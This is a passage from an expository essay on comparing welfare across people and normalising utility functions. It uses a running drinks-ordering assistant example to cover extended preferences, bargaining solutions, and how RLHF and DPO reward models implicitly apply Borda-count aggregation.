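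It may seem impossible for Ben to have such a preference, because he knows he can't be identical to Ann. Matthew Adler, who has defended a version of Harsanyi's approach, therefore reinterprets extended preferences as judgements about who is better off. But on this reading, extended preferences can't explain what makes Ann better off than Ben, because they are beliefs about whether she is better off.

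Greaves and Lederman think the puzzle is better solved with an idea that philosophers already need to explain beliefs about oneself. John Perry once saw a trail of sugar in a supermarket and knew that some shopper was making a mess, without realising that he was the shopper. When he realised it, he learned which person in the situation he was, rather than a new fact about whom the name "John Perry" referred to. Preferences can also be about which person one is. Ben can have such preferences while knowing who he is, just as a sick person can prefer being well while knowing that she won't recover. Greaves and Lederman represent each alternative as a pair, consisting of a complete description of the world and a person in it. Ben's ordinary preferences compare pairs in which he is the person, and his extended preferences also compare pairs with different people.

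A harder problem is that people may disagree about whom they would rather be. Harsanyi thought they couldn't disagree fundamentally. Causes such as upbringing and genes explain why one person wants adventure and another wants quiet. Harsanyi inferred that if we include those causes in the description of each life, everyone will rank the lives the same way. Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is for.

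In his example, as Greaves and Lederman tell it, Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil values money more. Olga would rather be an academic who values academic work than a banker who values banking, even if the description of the banker includes everything that made him value it. Neil has the opposite preference. Their upbringing has shaped how they rank lives described this fully, and including the upbringing in the descriptions doesn't undo its effect.

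We might accept the disagreement and look for a way to combine everyone's extended preferences into one ranking of welfare. Greaves and Lederman show that this can conflict with the idea that motivated the project, that a person's own preferences determine what is good for her. Suppose Neil would be the more successful academic and Olga the more successful banker, and both of them would rather be the more successful person in either career. We then get four comparisons:

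1. Olga as an academic is better off than Olga as a banker, because she prefers academic life for herself.
2. Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone would rather be her.
3. Neil as a banker is better off than Neil as an academic, because he prefers banking for himself.
4. Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone would rather be him.

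The comparisons run in a circle, so no ranking of welfare can fit all four. The circle would disappear if everyone had to accept each person's preferences about that person's own life. Olga would then have to agree that, if she were Neil, banking would be better. Harsanyi adopted this requirement, which he called the principle of acceptance, but Olga has no obvious reason to accept it. She can let Neil choose his own career and still hope that, if she were Neil, his wish to be a banker would be frustrated.

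A defender of extended preferences could say that fully informed, rational people know who is better off and never prefer the worse life. This claim supports the principle of acceptance. But if such people can still disagree about which of two people's lives is preferable, the claim also implies that neither life is better when they disagree. If even one person in a country of millions rationally preferred less education, a life with more education would not be better than another person's otherwise identical life with less.

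Alternatively, the defender could require rational preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly. Everyone would then have the same extended preferences, but the explanation would be circular. One life would be better than another because rational people preferred it, and people would be rational partly because they preferred the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining that 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics. Each person's rational preferences would also depend on everyone else's, so Olga's might have been different if Neil had never been born.

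These objections threaten extended preferences as an account of what makes one person better off than another. They matter less if we use extended preferences only as evidence of who is better off. The bartender has served both Ann and Ben for years, so his preference about whose place to take may be useful evidence for the programmer, as Eve's opinion of Adam was. Even then, the programmer should ask for his reasons because, as Daniel Hausman points out, people may prefer to be someone for reasons unrelated to welfare. Someone might rather be a persecuted hero than a comfortable coward without thinking the hero better off.

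### Hausman's argument from rankings

In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) concludes that preferences alone can't support welfare comparisons between people. He takes this to refute the view that everything we know about welfare comes from preferences. Hausman reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by taking literally the theory that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

He argues that, on that theory, asking whether Ann is better off than Ben means asking whether the world is higher in her ranking than in his. Counting places doesn't give a stable answer, because the count depends on which options we include. Beer is one place above the soft drink in Ann's ranking and one place below it in Ben's, so Ann's gain from beer equals Ben's loss. But if the bar adds two juices that Ben ranks between the soft drink and beer and Ann ranks below both, Ben's loss grows to three places while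 Ann's gain is still one, even though neither person's tastes have changed. And if we include lotteries, there are infinitely many places between any two drinks.

Expected utilities provide distances within a person's ranking, but Hausman thinks they help us compare people only if the ranking has a top and a bottom. All of a person's preferences are satisfied at the top and none at the bottom, so Hausman sees no sense in which Ann's bottom could be lower than Ben's. Anyone who suspects that Ann's worst outcome is worse than Ben's must have something besides preference satisfaction in mind, such as how much she would suffer. Hausman concludes that the preference-satisfaction theory permits only one method of comparison, which assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best.

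The ends of a person's scale are the best and worst outcomes they have conceived of, not just the best and worst available, and this has strange consequences. Suppose Ann and Ben lead equally pleasant lives, but Ann can imagine a far better life, while Ben can't imagine any better life. Ben is then at the top of his scale and Ann is not, so he counts as better off. If Ann reads a novel that describes horrors worse than any she had imagined, the bottom of her scale moves down and she counts as better off than before. Hausman takes such results to show that welfare isn't preference satisfaction.

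A defender could use the rankings people would have if fully informed, rather than their actual ones. The novel would then make no difference, since an informed Ann would already know about the horrors. But two people with very different capacities for suffering would still count as equally badly off at the bottom of their rankings, which Hausman finds just as hard to accept.

Greaves and Lederman suggest, and Hausman's argument doesn't rule out, that there may be basic facts about how strongly people want things, which can't be reduced to rankings or gambles. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If that is literally true, Adam and Eve were comparing the strength of two desires, and a ranking leaves that information out. Greaves and Lederman admit that hardly anyone has developed this view. If it is right, Adam's parents were looking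 for the right thing, but it doesn't tell the programmer how to measure a desire.

### Comparisons that hold over a range of weights

Robbins's argument is most convincing when two people's gains are nearly equal, and least convincing in a case like Sen's example of Nero burning Rome, where Nero's gain is compared with the other Romans' losses. Sen responded by letting the weights on people's utilities vary within limits and accepting only the comparisons that hold for every set of weights within those limits.

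Suppose the menu also includes cider, which has a utility of 3 for Ann and 9 for Ben. Suppose also that the programmer is confident that one of Ann's units matters at least as much as one of Ben's, and at most twice as much.

| Weight on Ann | Cider | Beer | Soft drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 13.5 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 15 | 24 | 22 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the soft drink to cider, so ranking those two needs no weights. Ann prefers beer to cider and Ben prefers cider to beer, but Ann gains 7 from beer and Ben loses 5, so beer has the higher total whenever her weight is above about 0.71. The programmer's whole range of weights is above that figure, so beer ranks above cider too. Beer and the soft drink remain unranked because the range includes 1.5, the weight at which their totals are equal. Learning more about Ann and Ben could narrow the range. Adam's parents can decide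 which soup to open because they know him, whereas a stranger should use a range so wide that neither soup ranks above the other.

Pivato develops a similar idea without starting from utility functions or weights. He describes a person's situation by a state of mind, which includes tastes, beliefs and memories, and a physical state, which includes health and wealth. He then ranks these pairs of states, but leaves many of them unranked against each other. Someone whose family is safe and healthy is better off than someone whose family is dying of haemorrhagic fever, on any reasonable view of welfare. If two people are in roughly equal circumstances, there may be no answer to which of them is better off. Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move money from the very rich to the very poor or pay for emergency medical care.

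Pivato's evidence that people can compare different minds comes from comparisons within a single life. An adult may know that she enjoys playing the piano more than she did as a teenager, although her tastes and character have changed. People who save for retirement believe the money will do their future selves more good than it does them now. Someone deciding whether to have therapy or take an addictive drug is choosing between futures in which she would have different desires. He argues that if people can make these comparisons, they can probably make some comparisons with other people too.

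Memory is biased, and nobody remembers being somebody else, so the argument supports the claim that such comparisons make sense better than the claim that people make them accurately. Pivato also explores the possibility that people judge accurately only for minds similar to their own. We could then compare two very different people through a chain of intermediate ones, provided that the judgements along the chain were consistent. For example, a mother who was a shy child may be a good judge of her shy son's welfare, and he may be a good judge of an even shyer friend's. But small errors could build up along the chain, so comparisons between very different minds would need wider ranges.

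The limits of a range are also uncertain. If the programmer can't say whether Ann's weight should be 1.4 or 1.6, it is odd to be certain that it can't be 2.01. The limits seem vague, like the boundary between bald and not bald. This matters only for options near the edge, and cider stays ruled out even if we double the upper limit or reduce the lower limit to 0.8.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

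Sen has long argued that people who live with deprivation may learn to want only what they can get. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Someone who has never had enough to eat may take great pleasure in small comforts and report that she is satisfied. Pivato contrasts a happy slave with a spoiled millionaire who pities himself. We may judge that the slave has lower welfare even if he feels happier.

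A hedonist who counts only felt happiness has to say that the slave is better off. Hausman's method gives the same answer if the slave can imagine nothing much better than his life, and this adds to Hausman's case against the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. Extended preferences give a better answer at first, since many people would rather be the complaining millionaire. But if the slave prefers his present life to being freed, the principle of acceptance requires everyone else to agree that he is better off enslaved.

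One response is to overrule the wishes of happy slaves and use what Pivato calls "laundered" preferences. That requires an independent view about which wishes to overrule. A list of goods such as health, education and freedom provides one, and comparisons are easy when one person scores higher on every item. When each person scores higher on some items, we have to weight the items, and as Kenneth Arrow observed, these weights are as hard to justify as weights on people. The monk who has freely chosen a bare cell would also score poorly on many lists, though he may be right to think that his life is going well. He may differ from the slave partly in how his preferences came about, but we can't tell that from people's choices.

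Jeffrey's children could have this problem too. Eve doesn't feel strongly about chowder, and that may simply be her taste. But if Adam has complained loudly at every lunch for years, she may have learned not to care. The comparison of how strongly they feel today would then be correct, but choosing the chowder again would continue the process that weakened her preference. An assistant that learns from Ann's and Ben's orders faces the same risk. If it always orders what Ann wants because she seems to care more, Ben may stop asking for anything else, and his new orders will confirm its estimate.

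### The utility monster

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined the opposite case, a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. If the monster gets 1,000 units of utility from every drink, however many it has had, a program that maximizes total utility will give it every drink in the bar. Nozick used the monster to argue against utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone to sacrifice everything to it.

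Hausman's method rules the monster out. The monster has a worst and a best outcome like everyone else, and moving from the worst to the best counts for no more than it does for Ben. If rankings were all we had, the claim that the monster always gains more wouldn't make sense. On the other accounts, the monster is possible. It might notice a thousand steps where Ann notices four, or feel pleasures so intense that anyone would rather be the monster.

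Ruling out the monster by definition seems unjustified, because we accept milder versions of the comparison. The child who needs a mosquito net gains far more than Donald loses, and most people think he has a good reason to give. However, the child's gains shrink once she is safe, whereas the monster's never do. Someone who finds the sacrifice to the monster outrageous can accept that it gains more but reject the rule of adding up gains, for example by giving priority to those who are worse off. We need a separate principle, as well as a comparison of gains, to decide who should get the drink.

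Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that technology could eventually produce such beings. A digital mind capable of feeling might run many times faster than a human brain and so have more experience in each hour. Its designers might make it capable of more intense pleasures than humans evolved to feel, and it might need few resources to live well. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

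The methods people use to compare their welfare with one another's would be a poor guide to the welfare of AI systems. Adam's parents can read his face because he has a body and a nervous system like theirs. A chain of similar minds linking Ann to a piece of software might be very long or have gaps. Counting noticeable steps would be worse, because a programmer could multiply a system's steps by making its choices more precise, whether or not it felt anything. If every mind had the same range from worst to best, designers couldn't increase a system's claim this way, but they could still multiply the claim by running a thousand copies of the system.

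## Putting separate utility functions on a common scale

The programmer still needs to know how much weight to give one of Ann's units relative to one of Ben's, and may have no evidence about which of them would gain more. The weight can instead be calculated from the utility functions themselves, using a normalisation, which is a rule that fixes the zero and unit of each function so that several can be added. An assistant with only one customer may also need such a rule if what she wants is uncertain.

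### One customer and two hypotheses

Alex Mennen's LessWrong post *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* illustrates the problem with an example, adapted here to drinks. The assistant knows that a new customer, Dee, prefers beer to a soft drink and a soft drink to nothing, but not by how much. On Dee's utility scale, beer is either twice or ten times as far above nothing as the soft drink is, and the assistant thinks both equally likely. There is a 20 per cent chance that the bar has beer, and if it doesn't, Dee gets nothing.

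| | Nothing | Soft drink | Beer | Trying for beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft drink fixed at 1** | | | | |
| Beer twice as far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Beer ten times as far | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 |
| **Beer fixed at 1** | | | | |
| Beer twice as far | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Beer ten times as far | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the programmer fixes the soft drink at 1, trying for the beer wins by 1.2 to 1, but if the programmer fixes beer at 1, the soft drink wins by 0.3 to 0.2. Both halves of the table use the same two hypotheses and probabilities. The first half assumes that a soft drink does Dee equal good on either hypothesis, so beer might be wonderful. The second assumes that beer does her equal good on either hypothesis, so the soft drink might be nearly worthless.

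The assistant could ask Dee whether she would take a 20 per cent chance of beer over a soft drink. Her answer would show which hypothesis is true, so the assistant would not need to average across hypotheses. The difficulty arises when it must act before it can ask, which is common for a system that learns its user's values as it goes along.

Mennen suggests using whatever the person knows best to fix the unit. If Dee has a soft drink every day and has hardly ever tried beer, her doubt is probably about beer, so the first half of the table seems right. He admits this is hard to make precise, and the suggestion doesn't help if both drinks are new to her.

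Philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which ethical theory is true. A popular proposal is to score each action by every theory, multiply each score by one's confidence in that theory, and add the results. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that an AI system trained on such a sum would give undue weight to any theory whose scores happened to be expressed in "micro-utils" instead of "utils".

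*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, gives an example in which the choice of unit determines almost every conclusion. Total utilitarians judge a population by the sum of its members' welfare, and average utilitarians by the average. If we assume that the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, then far more is at stake on the total view in a world of billions. The total view then determines the answer to nearly every question about population size, even for someone who thinks it is unlikely to be true. If we assume instead that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view determines nearly every answer.

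### Counting everyone's worst-to-best step equally

The simplest rule gives 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to the best. For every option x,

v(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

This zero–one rule turns Ann's numbers for nothing, the soft drink and beer into 0, 0.6 and 1, and Ben's into 0, 1 and 0.4. The soft drink has the highest total, 1.6, compared with 1.4 for beer. Doubling Ann's original numbers, or adding 20 to them, makes no difference, because the formula cancels both changes.

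The rule treats the step from worst to best as equally large for everyone. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* expresses this as a trade-off between chances, in which moving one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst option to her best counts as much as doing the same for Ben. As a claim about fairness, the rule means that nobody's full range of outcomes should matter more than anyone else's. Hausman instead defended it as the only comparison that makes sense if welfare is preference satisfaction, and he applied it to everything a person has conceived of rather than to a menu of options.

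The rule can give odd results when applied to a menu. Suppose Ann and Ben have to order something. Both rank having nothing last, so losing that option shouldn't matter. But now the soft drink is Ann's worst option and beer is Ben's, so each drink gets 1 from one person and 0 from the other, and the drinks tie.

Adding a drink can even reverse the choice. Suppose the bar starts selling tomato juice. Ann likes it as much as water, so it gets 4 on her scale. Ben dislikes it so much that he is indifferent between having nothing and a coin toss for tomato juice or a soft drink, so tomato juice gets −10 on his scale. His range is now 20 units instead of 10, and his normalised numbers are 0.5 for nothing, 0.7 for beer and 1 for the soft drink. Beer now wins by 1.7 to 1.6, even though nobody would order the tomato juice.

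Any such rule violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, consider this drawback acceptable. They quote an argument that we can learn whose preference between two options is stronger only from how each person ranks those options against other things. They therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the group respond to the intensity of people's preferences, and prove that the zero–one rule is the only one that satisfies the resulting axioms for lotteries.

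This is a good defence of the tie. With only two drinks on the menu, the assistant knows only that Ann prefers one and Ben the other, so it has no reason to favour either. Letting the tomato juice break the tie is harder to defend. Ben's disgust shows that the difference between beer and a soft drink is small compared with other things that could happen to him. But this strengthens Ann's claim only if his full range, including the tomato juice, matters exactly as much as hers, and the rule assumes this without evidence.

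### Equal influence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that the zero–one rule doesn't give people equal influence. Suppose a menu has ten drinks. One customer cares only about whether a drink contains alcohol, so he gives five drinks 0 and the other five 1. Another loves one drink, hates one, and gives the other eight between 0.45 and 0.55. When the choice is between two of those eight, she has at most 0.1 at stake, while he has 1 at stake if exactly one of them is alcoholic. He will get his way in nearly all such cases.

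In their own example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to an absolutist view on which every act is either right or wrong, and lying is wrong. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories' utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Her 1 per cent confidence in absolutism then outweighs her 99 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, so she tells the murderer the truth.

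*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) mathematically defines this kind of domination by an improbable theory. It proposes choosing the option with the highest median score across theories, or the highest average after trimming the extremes. These methods limit the influence of one extreme score, but a median of scores from different theories is meaningful only if the scores are already on a common scale.

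Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. The formula is

v(x) = (u(x) − m) / s,

where m is the average of the person's utilities over the options and s is their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. On the ten-drink menu, s is 0.5 for the customer who cares only about alcohol and about 0.23 for the other. Dividing by s more than doubles her numbers relative to his.

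They give two arguments for this rule. The first treats a utility function as a point in space, so with three options, Ann's is the point (0, 6, 10). Someone who gave every option the same number would have no influence on how the totals rank the options, and all such functions lie on one straight line. The further a person's point is from that line, the more influence the person has. The point on the line nearest to Ann's is (5.33, 5.33, 5.33), her average repeated three times. Her distance from it is proportional to her standard deviation, so people at equal distances from the line have equal variances.

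The argument depends on how we measure distance. If we use only the coordinate that differs most, instead of straight-line distance, equal distances mean equal ranges, which gives the zero–one rule again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think straight-line distance is the most natural choice but concede that it isn't obviously correct.

Their second argument draws on voting theory. If we give one theory slightly more weight, without knowing how the remaining weight is divided, the decision will occasionally change, and the new choice will be better by that theory's standard. Under some assumptions about our ignorance, the expected improvement is the same for every theory exactly when the variances are equal. If we ignore the size of the improvement and count only the chance of changing the decision, we should equalise the average gap between pairs of options instead. They find it more natural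 to count the size of the improvement, and tentatively conclude that equalising variance is best.

Ann's numbers are the mirror image of Ben's. She has two options near the top and one at the bottom, while he has one at the top and two near the bottom. Both standard deviations are 4.11, so the soft drink wins again, by 3.9 to 3.4. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use mirror images to reject rules that equalise the distance from the average option to the best, or from the worst to the average. The distance from the average to the best is 4.67 for Ann and 5.33 for Ben, so equalising it would give Ann's units more weight for no apparent reason.

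Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, is more sympathetic to that rule. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he argues that an agent's job is to get from a random choice to the best one, so the difference in utility between the two is meaningful.

Without the option of having nothing, equalising variance also gives a tie. Ann's standard deviation falls to 2 and Ben's to 3, so dividing by them turns her gap of 4 units and his gap of 6 into gaps of 2. With two options, each person has only one gap and the rule always makes these gaps equal, so the choice becomes a majority vote. Condorcet found that with three voters, such as three customers, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

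For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would normalise over all the choices a person might face instead of one menu at a time. This also allows a choice to matter more to one person than to another. If Ben were allergic to something in the beer, rescaling each menu separately would give his allergy only as much weight as Ann's taste.

The programmer must then decide how much weight each option gets in the average and the variance. One suggestion is to use the probability that someone would have given to facing each option before learning anything about the world, but few programmers could work that out. The weights can change what the assistant orders. If beer is so rare that it gets almost no weight, and ordering nothing and ordering the soft drink get half each, Ann's standard deviation is 3 and Ben's is 5. Her 4 units then count for 1.33 and his 6 for 1.2, so the assistant orders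 the beer.

Armstrong's main worry is about duplicates. Suppose the soft drink comes in twelve colours, which neither Ann nor Ben cares about, and the program lists each colour as a separate option with equal weight. Ann's standard deviation falls to 1.92 and Ben's to 2.90. Dividing by these turns her 4 units into 2.08 and his 6 into 2.07, so beer narrowly wins. The programmer could treat the colours as one option, but an AI system in a complicated world would need a way to tell which differences are irrelevant. The zero–one rule avoids the problem because duplicates never change the best or the worst option. Armstrong was surprised that this "simplistic" rule had all the desirable formal properties he compared.

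### What bargainers would accept

A different approach starts from what would happen if Ann and Ben couldn't agree. In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), the mathematician John Nash sets both people's utilities to zero at that outcome, the disagreement point d, and leaves their units free. His solution is the option that maximises the product of their gains,

(u₁(x) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(d)).

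If people get nothing when they fail to agree, this is the electricity operator's benchmark rule, under which the soft drink beats beer by 60 to 40 whatever units are used.

Nash also allows lotteries. Suppose the assistant orders beer with probability p and the soft drink otherwise. Ann then expects 6 + 4p and Ben expects 10 − 6p, and the product is

(6 + 4p)(10 − 6p) = 60 + 4p − 24p².

This is largest when p is 1/12. Ann then expects 6.33 and Ben 9.5. A slightly higher chance of beer would raise her gain and lower his by the same percentage, so the rule gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in gains.

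Nash derived the product from four conditions. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them as follows:

1. Pareto optimality: no available agreement would be better for one person without being worse for another.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain the same amount.
3. Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a person's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
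4. Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, it is still the agreement.

We can illustrate the proof with Ann and Ben's numbers. Scale invariance lets us divide her gains by 6.33 and his by 9.5, so that the 1/12 lottery gives each of them 1. The soft drink then gives Ann 0.95 and Ben 1.05, and beer gives Ann 1.58 and Ben 0.42. Both pairs add up to 2, and no available lottery has a higher total. Imagine a larger problem that contains all these options and is symmetric between the two people, but in which no total exceeds 2 either. Its solution must give each person 1, by symmetry and Pareto optimality. That outcome is also available in the original problem, so it is the solution there too, by contraction independence.

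The tomato juice can no longer affect the choice, but the disagreement point can. Suppose the bar serves free water to people who don't order. Ann's utility for water is 4, and Ben's is 0 because he is indifferent between water and nothing. Relative to water, Ann gains 2 from the soft drink and 6 from beer, while Ben's gains are still 10 and 4. The product of their gains is now 24 for beer and 20 for the soft drink, so beer wins. With lotteries, the probability of beer rises from 1/12 to 7/12. Ann does better because she has less to lose if they fail to agree.

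That may be how people negotiate, but it is less clearly fair. If Ann could threaten to make a scene that would lower Ben's utility by 5 units and leave hers unchanged, the disagreement point would be 0 for her and −5 for him, and the probability of beer would be 1/2. According to Kıbrıs, a bargaining rule can either describe what negotiators will do or recommend what an arbitrator should choose. Nash meant his rule as a description, and he justified symmetry as "equality of bargaining skill". An assistant that uses the Nash product to choose for two friends is acting as an arbitrator, so it matters whether a person's power to walk away or make threats should improve their chance of getting the drink they prefer.

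Nash's rule also puts cautious people at a disadvantage. Suppose Ben shares the drink with Cal, who enjoys every drink as much as Ann does but whose dislike of risk gives the soft drink a utility of 8. The product is then (8 + 2p)(10 − 6p), which is largest when p is 0, so Cal gets no chance of beer. Kıbrıs reports the general result that, under Nash's rule, a person's payoff rises as their opponent becomes more averse to risk.

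### An equal share of what each could hope for

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reach a different solution by keeping the first three conditions but replacing contraction independence with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that if new options appear and the other person's best possible result stays the same, you don't end up worse off.

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the bar offers to add a slice of lemon to the soft drink, which raises Ann's utility for it from 6 to 6.3 and makes no difference to Ben. With lemon, the product is largest when the assistant orders the soft drink for certain. Ann's expected utility falls from 6.33 to 6.3 because she no longer has a small chance of getting a beer.

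The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the largest gain each person could get from any agreement that is no worse for the other than disagreement. It then gives each person the same share of that gain, and makes the share as large as possible. If aᵢ is the highest utility person i could get in this way, the rule chooses the lottery with the highest value of

the smaller of (u₁(x) − u₁(d)) / (a₁ − u₁(d)) and (u₂(x) − u₂(d)) / (a₂ − u₂(d)).

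Without the lemon, Ann and Ben could each gain at most 10. Their shares are equal when 6 + 4p = 10 − 6p, where p is the probability of beer, so p is 0.4 and each expects a gain of 7.6, or 76 per cent of the largest possible. With the lemon, both expect 7.71, so Ann is better off, as the axiom requires. If the assistant can't use a lottery, it orders the soft drink, because that gives Ann 60 per cent of her largest gain, while beer would give Ben only 40 per cent of his.

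The fairness claim here is that people should make equal sacrifices compared with what they might have had. But this makes the result depend on options that nobody will choose. Suppose the bar also has champagne, with a utility of 12 for Ann and 0 for Ben. Nash's solution stays at 1/12. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, however, the probability of beer rises from 0.4 to 0.54, because Ann could now hope for 12. Ben could complain that he is worse off because of a drink that nobody will order.

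Both bargaining rules divide out each person's units before comparing gains. Kıbrıs contrasts them with an egalitarian rule that gives everyone the same gain in utility. For Ann and Ben, this rule also sets the probability of beer at 0.4, but doubling Ann's numbers lowers that probability to 0. To use the egalitarian rule, the programmer would already have to know that one of Ann's units was worth as much as one of Ben's.

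### Whether a convention is good enough

None of these rules uses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose Ben is parched after a long run and Ann is hardly thirsty. If his choices between gambles over drinks still give utilities of 0, 4 and 10, every rule gives the same answer as before. A critic can therefore say that normalisation replaces the comparison of welfare with a convention instead of solving the problem of how to make it.

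Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes a normalisation might have. It might be meant to describe how people's utilities really compare, in which case Ben's thirst is a counterexample. It might express a decision to give people equal influence whatever the true comparison is, as elections give each citizen one vote without assuming that they all have the same amount at stake. Someone who worries about utility monsters may want this. Or it might be a convention, adopted because we think there is no fact about how the utilities compare but have to choose somehow.

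The last two aims suggest a reply to the critic. A programmer who adds up the stored numbers without normalising them is also using a convention, and a worse one, because nobody chose it for a reason. As Mennen writes in the comments on his post, "there's no such thing as an unweighted sum". A fixed rule also makes it harder for the programmer to favour a friend. The reply is weaker when good evidence is available. If the assistant knows that Ben has just been running, it would be perverse to ignore this because the formula doesn't include it.

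The appeal to equal influence is also weaker when the utility functions are rival hypotheses about one person. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that a theory, unlike Ann or Ben, can't be treated unfairly. For Dee, both the zero–one rule and equal variance favour the soft drink, but that is no reason to order it if she has always found soft drinks pleasant enough and is unsure only how much she would love beer.

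Commenters on Armstrong's post discuss setting the unit by giving an extra dollar the same value under every utility function. The assistant's choice would then not depend on remote possibilities such as the worst drink imaginable. But a function that assigns little value to money would get enormous weight, since its numbers would have to be scaled up until a dollar counted as much as under the others. To reduce this risk, one commenter suggests using a small fraction of everything a person owns instead of a dollar. Armstrong replies that the value of a dollar reflects only a person's present circumstances, and that two very similar utility functions could get very different weights.

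The programmer has to choose a set of options as well as a rule, and whether the set includes tomato juice, champagne or a list of colours can change the order. People who know the rule can also gain by exaggerating their preferences, and Armstrong notes that no reasonable rule of this kind prevents this. The programmer should at least fix the option set and the disagreement point before finding out whether those choices favour Ann or Ben.

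## Training one AI system on many people's judgements

The programmer can question Ann and Ben at length, but a company that sells the assistant to a thousand bars can't question every customer that way. It will probably show each customer two drinks, record which one they pick, and fit one set of scores to all the answers. Developers of language models similarly pool many annotators' comparisons and fit one reward model to them, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula.

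*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that all the leading laboratories use RLHF, though the company statements it cites concern older systems such as Google's Bard. Some laboratories also train their models on written principles. These documents combine many people's views too, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement between annotators as noise in their readings of one shared scale. That is reasonable if they are checking a sum and some of them make mistakes. But if 60 per cent of annotators prefer beer and 40 per cent can't stand it, answering more carefully won't make them agree. The fitted scores combine their conflicting preferences, so the reward model acts as a rule for group decisions, even if nobody intended it to.

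### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose the menu has beer, a soft drink and cider. Sixty per cent of customers rank beer first, the soft drink second and cider last. The other 40 per cent rank the soft drink first, cider second and beer last. Everyone chooses according to their ranking, and every pair of drinks comes up equally often.

| Choice | What customers choose | What the best-fitting scores imply |
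|---|---|---|
| Beer over soft drink | 60% | 42% |
| Beer over cider | 60% | 78% |
| Soft drink over cider | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores reproduces the middle column. The best fit gives cider 0, beer 1.24 and the soft drink 1.55, so the soft drink scores highest although most customers prefer beer to it. The fitted percentages are wrong for every pair, but each drink wins the same share of its comparisons in both columns: 70 per cent for the soft drink, 60 per cent for beer and 20 per cent for cider.

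These averages are called Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If there is unlimited data and the software can give each option any score, the Bradley–Terry method always ranks options by their Borda scores.

The derivation is short. Let q(z) be the chance that z comes up as the alternative, let P(y over z) be the share of choices that go to y, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the Bradley–Terry formula for a lead of d. The software looks for the scores r that make all the choices most probable. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference to that probability, which requires

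Σ_z q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z q(z) P(y over z).

The right side is y's Borda score. The left side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher r. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

If every pair comes up equally often, this is the rule of 2, 1 and 0 points that violates Arrow's independence condition. It favours options that few people dislike over options that a narrow majority prefers. That may be what the company wants if the 60 per cent like beer only slightly better and the rest hate it. But the rule would make the same choice if the 60 per cent loved beer and the rest hardly cared.

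Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows the same rule. They give an example in which the rule picks an option that few people want much. Three equally common types of reader compare summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who like detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers in a hurry | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
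| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others 50.3 per cent of the time, so it has the highest Borda score. The readers who slightly prefer it choose it 73 per cent of the time. The strong preferences on the other side can't make up for this, because a reader can't choose the long summary more than 100 per cent of the time, however strongly they prefer it.

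The result also depends on how often the developers show each alternative. In another of their examples, two equally common types of people judge three answers. The first type's utilities for the answers are 6, 1 and 4, and the second type's are 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. DPO favours it if the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives, but favours the first answer if the third makes up 4 per cent. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. The researchers also estimated utilities for the answer options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions, and the top option in 136.

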